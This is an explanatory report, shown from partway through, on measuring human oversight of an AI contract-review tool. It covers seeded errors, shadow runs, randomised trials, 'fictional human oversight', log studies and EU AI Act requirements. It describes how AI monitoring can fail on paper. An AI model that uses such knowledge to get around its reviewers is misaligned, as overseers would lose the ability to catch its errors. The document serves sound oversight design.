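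| Needless escalation rate | Cases passed on without need / cases passed on | Notes by the person who received them | A tool that hands over almost nothing may score well |
| Time until a person acts | Time of first effective action − time the problem arose | Time stamps and case notes | Opening a case can look like acting on it |

How common harmful overrides appear depends on the denominator. In the earlier table of 3,200 cells, 160 of them wrong, the officer corrects 112 errors. If the officer also spoils 1% of the 3,040 correct cells, that adds about 30 errors. The harmful override rate is then 1% of correct cells, but 21% of the officer's changes are harmful. Only the 1% belongs in the formula for the final error rate. A count of overrides from the tool's log would give neither figure, because it would combine the 30 harmful changes with the 112 useful ones.

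Missed escalations are the hardest to count. Suppose 40 of the 400 contracts need the lawyer's decision, and the tool escalates 50 contracts, including 30 of those 40. The needless escalation rate is 20/50, or 40%, which the lawyer can calculate from the 50 contracts received. The missed escalation rate is 10/40, or 25%, but the ten missed contracts are among the 350 that the tool did not escalate. A random check of 70 of these would find about two, which is too few for a useful estimate.

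For the last measure, the department should report the slowest tenth of cases as well as the median. If the lawyer usually answers within an hour but takes two weeks over the hardest contracts, the median would not reflect the cases most likely to miss a notice deadline. Measuring time from the tool's alert would also leave out late handovers like those in the Alibaba trial.

### Running the tool unseen beside current work

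The safest first study is a shadow run. The tool processes live contracts, but the officer fills in the rows by hand as usual and never sees the tool's output. An expert then compares the two versions. The tool's errors can't do harm, and the department learns the tool's error rate on its own contracts, the officer's error rate without the tool, and how often both make the same mistake.

If the two versions differ on 50 of the 400 rows, the expert has to open those 50 contracts to see which version is right. The expert should also open a random sample of the other 350, because the tool and the officer may have made the same error there. The department can also compare the contracts the tool would have escalated with those the officer took to the lawyer.

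Experts will disagree about some rows. In Reynolds's design, the lawyers mark such cases as disputed rather than forcing agreement. Dropping difficult cases would make the tool look more accurate than it is. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups of GPT-4o gave the same answer, the default set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its answers had changed.

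A shadow run can't provide a detection rate, because nobody reviews the tool's output under working conditions until the officer starts using the tool.

### Seeding errors

If the detection rate is p, and the department wants to estimate it to within a margin E with 95% confidence, the number of errors it needs is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E².

For a detection rate near 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 62 errors. If the tool gets 2% of cells wrong, an expert would have to recheck about 3,100 cells, nearly the whole table, to find 62 natural errors. At two minutes a cell, that would take about 103 hours. A margin of 5 points would require 246 errors and about 12,300 cells. Seeding errors takes much less work because the department already knows where they are.

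The formula assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that missing one doesn't make the officer more likely to miss another. This may not hold for errors in the same contract. If the department puts four seeds in each contract, and results within a contract have a correlation of 0.3, it needs 62 × (1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 118 seeds. Putting one seed in each of 62 contracts avoids most of this problem, but if only one officer takes part, the result still describes only that officer.

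The seeded errors also have to resemble the tool's real mistakes. In the earlier comparison of two tools, the officer caught only half of tool B's errors because most were omissions. A study that seeded only false entries, which are easier to invent, would have reported a detection rate of 95%. The best source of seeds is the list of errors from the shadow run, and the study should report results separately for each kind of error.

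Even realistic seeds can make review look more effective than it is, because they make errors more common and people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common. Adding 62 errors to a table with about 64 natural ones roughly doubles the error rate. The department can reduce this effect by spreading the seeds over several months, but it then has to wait longer for the result.

The same method works for escalation and needs far fewer cases than a random check. The department can plant contracts that should go to the lawyer, for example by removing an amendment from the folder the tool searches. It then records whether the tool or the officer sends each contract to the lawyer, and how long the lawyer takes to act. With 30 such contracts, it could estimate an escalation rate near 80% to within about 14 percentage points.

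The most serious risk of seeding is that someone uses work that still contains a planted error. Someone other than the reviewer should keep a list of every seed with its correct value, and the workflow should restore those values before the manager can sign. In medicine, seeds belong in simulated cases or copies of records, as in Biro's experiment with fictitious patients. A department shouldn't seed live work unless it can guarantee that it will remove every seed in time.

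Seeding also means deceiving colleagues, at least briefly. A fair arrangement is to tell staff in advance that some errors will be deliberate, why, and who will see the results, without saying where the errors are. The notice may make reviewers more careful. The estimate remains valid if seeding is permanent, because the extra care is then part of the normal workflow, but the detection rate may fall afterwards if seeding lasts only a month.

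Managers should be wary of using the results to judge individuals. An officer who catches eight of ten seeds could have a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%. Staff who fear punishment may also flag everything, which would raise both the detection rate and the number of needless escalations. It is better to use the results to show reviewers soon afterwards what they missed, which also lets them benefit from the time they spent on the test.

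### Randomising workers or cases

The department needs a randomised trial to find out whether the tool improves the work compared with doing it by hand, because a shadow run and seeding can't show that. In the trial, the department randomly selects who uses the tool or which contracts they use it for.

Randomising workers, as Alibaba did, keeps the groups apart and allows habits to form, but it requires many workers. If six officers each handle 500 rows, even a correlation of 0.02 between rows handled by the same officer means the 3,000 rows provide about as much information as 270 independent ones.

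Randomising contracts suits a small department better, since each officer does some with the tool and some without. But methods learned with the tool can carry over to contracts done without it, and staff may hold back work they don't want to do by hand, as developers did in METR's second trial. In Reynolds's design, no lawyer reviews two drafts of the same request, so remembering one draft can't affect the review of another.

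Small trials are better at measuring time than rare errors. Suppose officers get 3% of rows wrong by hand and 1.5% wrong with the tool. The department has 400 rows, but it would need about 1,500 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, even if all the rows were independent. The Swedish mammography trial was very large and still left the effect on later cancers uncertain.

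Comparing detection rates takes fewer cases. The department needs about 36 seeded errors per tool to distinguish a detection rate of 80% with one tool from 50% with another, but about 290 per tool to distinguish 80% from 70%. With 400 contracts, it could therefore sensibly randomise them to measure time, seed errors to measure detection, and recheck a sample of the finished rows.

### Monitoring after launch and after each update

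After launch, the department can keep seeding errors at a low rate. Twenty a month would give 60 a quarter, enough to notice a large fall in the detection rate but not a small one. The department should also keep rechecking a random sample of approved rows, because incident reports include only the errors that somebody has discovered.

Reynolds recommends deciding in advance which events call for a new test, such as a new model, a changed search index, different instructions, a new kind of request or a serious incident. After each event, the department needs to retest only what the event affects. If the vendor replaces the model, the department can reuse its sample of contracts, correct answers and scoring rules, but it has to test the new output. If the department halves the time allowed for review, it can keep its figure for the tool's error rate but has to measure the detection rate again.

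To compare two versions of a tool, the department needs to know how much the old version's answers vary between runs. Yorke ran the same set-up five times. On average, two runs gave different answers to 2.78% of questions, and the answers to 5.42% of questions changed at least once across the five runs. If a new version of the contract tool changes 3% of cells, that may be no more than normal variation. An expert should still check some of the changed cells, since a few may be new errors in places the officer has learned to trust.

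In *AI benchmarks are broken*, an MIT Technology Review article, Aristidou (2026) proposes a longer study. Evaluators would test how teams work with AI over months, instead of comparing AI with individual people on isolated tasks. This could capture changes that a two-hour experiment can't, such as officers losing practice at reading contracts or the lawyer gradually receiving more of the work.

However, staff may leave, suppliers may rewrite their contracts, and the vendor may update the model during those six months, so comparing June with December won't tell the department which change made the difference. If it has several teams, it could introduce the tool to each at a randomly chosen date and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. If it has only one team, it would probably do better to track the same measures over time and treat the results as warning signs.

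### Oversight that exists only on paper

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for when a person formally reviews AI output but can't in practice judge it independently, perhaps because they have too little time, evidence, expertise or authority. The paper is a perspective piece with no new data, so it can't show how common this is, but a department can easily check for it.

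Time is the simplest thing to check. If the officer has four hours for the contract table, that leaves 36 seconds per row, or 4.5 seconds per cell. Nobody can open a sixty-page contract and find a clause in that time. The department can therefore tell before buying anything that the officer won't review most cells, even if the procedure requires it.

Kasneci and Kasneci propose monitoring review time, the detection rate for seeded errors, and rates of override and escalation. The detection rate is the most informative because it is the only one that shows whether the officer notices errors known to be there. Few changes or long review times can have more than one explanation, as with the AI scribes.

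However, a reviewer who detects an error may not have the authority to correct it. An officer might notice a wrong notice period, report it, and find that the manager has signed anyway. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend checking whether reviewers could change outcomes. The department can test this by following a planted escalation until somebody corrects the row or stops the sign-off. Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend minimum time budgets for safety-critical decisions, one named person responsible for safety, and failure thresholds at which the organisation withdraws the tool.

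### What logs can show

Logs are attractive because they cost little and cover everyone. In the largest example here, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude on its consumer website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. Anthropic supplied the data, and a Stanford University team analysed them independently. To protect privacy, an AI model labelled the conversations and grouped them into clusters, and the researchers saw only the clusters.

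The model sorted tasks into four levels by stakes, based on how hard they were to undo, who would see the result and how much harm an error could do. It also classified what users mainly did with the output. They used it directly in 21% of conversations at the lowest level and 13% at the highest. They substantially reworked it in 46% at the lowest level, 60% at the second highest and 52% at the highest. This is encouraging evidence that people take more care when more is at stake. A small laboratory study could not have covered so many kinds of work.

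But we can't tell from the logs whether that care caught any errors. Between the second-highest and highest levels, the share of conversations in which users mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%, while reworking fell. Shao and colleagues interpret this in one place as close scrutiny before relying on the output, and in another as a possible weakening of oversight. The data are consistent with both interpretations, because nobody knows which outputs were wrong.

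The team found friction, such as a misunderstanding or a false statement, in 49.7% of conversations, and users tried to resolve it in 78.7% of those. When users corrected a factual error, the outcome was productive 76.8% of the time. The same problem prevents these figures from serving as a detection rate, since a user who didn't notice a false statement would have had no reason to object to it. Users may also have edited the output after leaving the website.

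The labels are uncertain. The researchers checked each label by comparing the AI's labelling with their own on ten conversations from another dataset. Agreement started at 56%, and they improved the instructions until it reached 100% on the same ten conversations. Agreement would probably be lower on new conversations.

An organisation's own logs can be much more useful because the organisation can link them to the finished work. The purchasing department could match each row's review time and edits to the seeded errors and the expert's rechecks. It might find that officers catch few omissions in rows they approve within twenty seconds. It could then use the log to choose rows for a second look, though it would have to check from time to time that the pattern still held.

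### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's text of Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for problems, interpret and override its output, and halt it safely. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

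According to Yorke, organisations that use these systems must ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support, and must suspend use under certain conditions. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. That notice doesn't have to mention seeded errors, but an employer could explain them at the same time.

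The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the current dates. The rules apply to the Annex III uses from December 2027 and to AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I from 2 August 2028. They generally cover systems already in use before those dates only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

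Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate. The UK and EU documents that Yorke analysed also let organisations choose many of their own measures and thresholds. In one UK testing framework's example, reviewers must judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. Reviewers who miss errors will judge more outputs acceptable, so poor review makes that threshold easier to pass. Testing overseers with seeded errors would give an organisation better evidence that they can provide the oversight the law requires.

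### What developers and deployers can each supply

Developers and deployers (the organisations that use the tool) hold different parts of the evidence. Reynolds argues that neither alone can justify the whole argument from benchmark to consequences.

The developer knows exactly which model it tested, with which instructions and tools, and where the model failed. It can also tell buyers about updates and say which ones invalidate its test results. Buyers should ask for results on individual questions, or at least on each kind of question, because averages can hide large changes. Reynolds cites tests in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, scores on individual questions moved by an average of nearly seven percentage points, but gains and losses cancelled out, so the overall score typically moved by less than one point.

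The deployer knows which cases arrive, what counts as a usable result, how long staff have to check it and whether errors reach a customer. A developer cannot measure the contracts officer's detection rate from outside the deployment. The deployer can also report failures that the developer's tests missed.

Some evidence may be unavailable to both the vendor and the department. If nobody can find out whether wrong table entries caused missed deadlines, neither can justifiably claim that the tool prevents missed deadlines. Yorke suggests a short record of the intended use, the version tested, any excluded cases, the review rule and the person responsible, with a plain statement of what nobody has tested. A buyer could make such a record part of the purchase contract.

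### Slow, costly and soon outdated

Many organisations will object that local studies take too long, cost too much and describe a tool that the vendor has already replaced. The full trial in Reynolds's example supports the objection on cost, because it needs 400 requests, 800 drafts, independent lists of authorities and several groups of lawyers.

Reynolds replies that the design is meant for a broad, precise claim and that a narrower claim needs less evidence. A firm could check some closed files, run the tool in shadow mode for a while and log incidents, then approve only a limited use. The purchasing department could seed 62 errors at five minutes each, plant 30 escalation cases at ten minutes each and recheck 200 finished cells at two minutes each. This would take about 17 hours, compared with 107 hours to review every cell once at two minutes each.

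If three of the 200 cells rechecked in the small study were wrong, the final error rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4.3%. That may be enough to rule out the 10% error rate that the department feared, but not to promise the manager that fewer than 1% of cells would be wrong. Whether the department needs a more precise estimate depends on how much harm an error would do. A tool that drafts internal meeting notes may need little more than spot checks.

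Updates make any result go out of date sooner, but the department can reuse its contracts, correct answers and seeds, so the second study takes less work than the first. Results about people may also last longer than results about models. If officers catch few omissions because the screen shows only the tool's entry, a better model won't help them catch more. The department should still repeat a short seeded test after a major upgrade, since officers may check a better tool's output less carefully.

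The objection is strongest when a vendor changes the model without notice and won't let customers keep a tested version. Reynolds accepts that frequent changes sometimes make a use impractical, and otherwise recommends a narrower or conditional approval. The department could let the tool propose entries for the contract table but require the officer to read the original clause for every expiry date and notice period.
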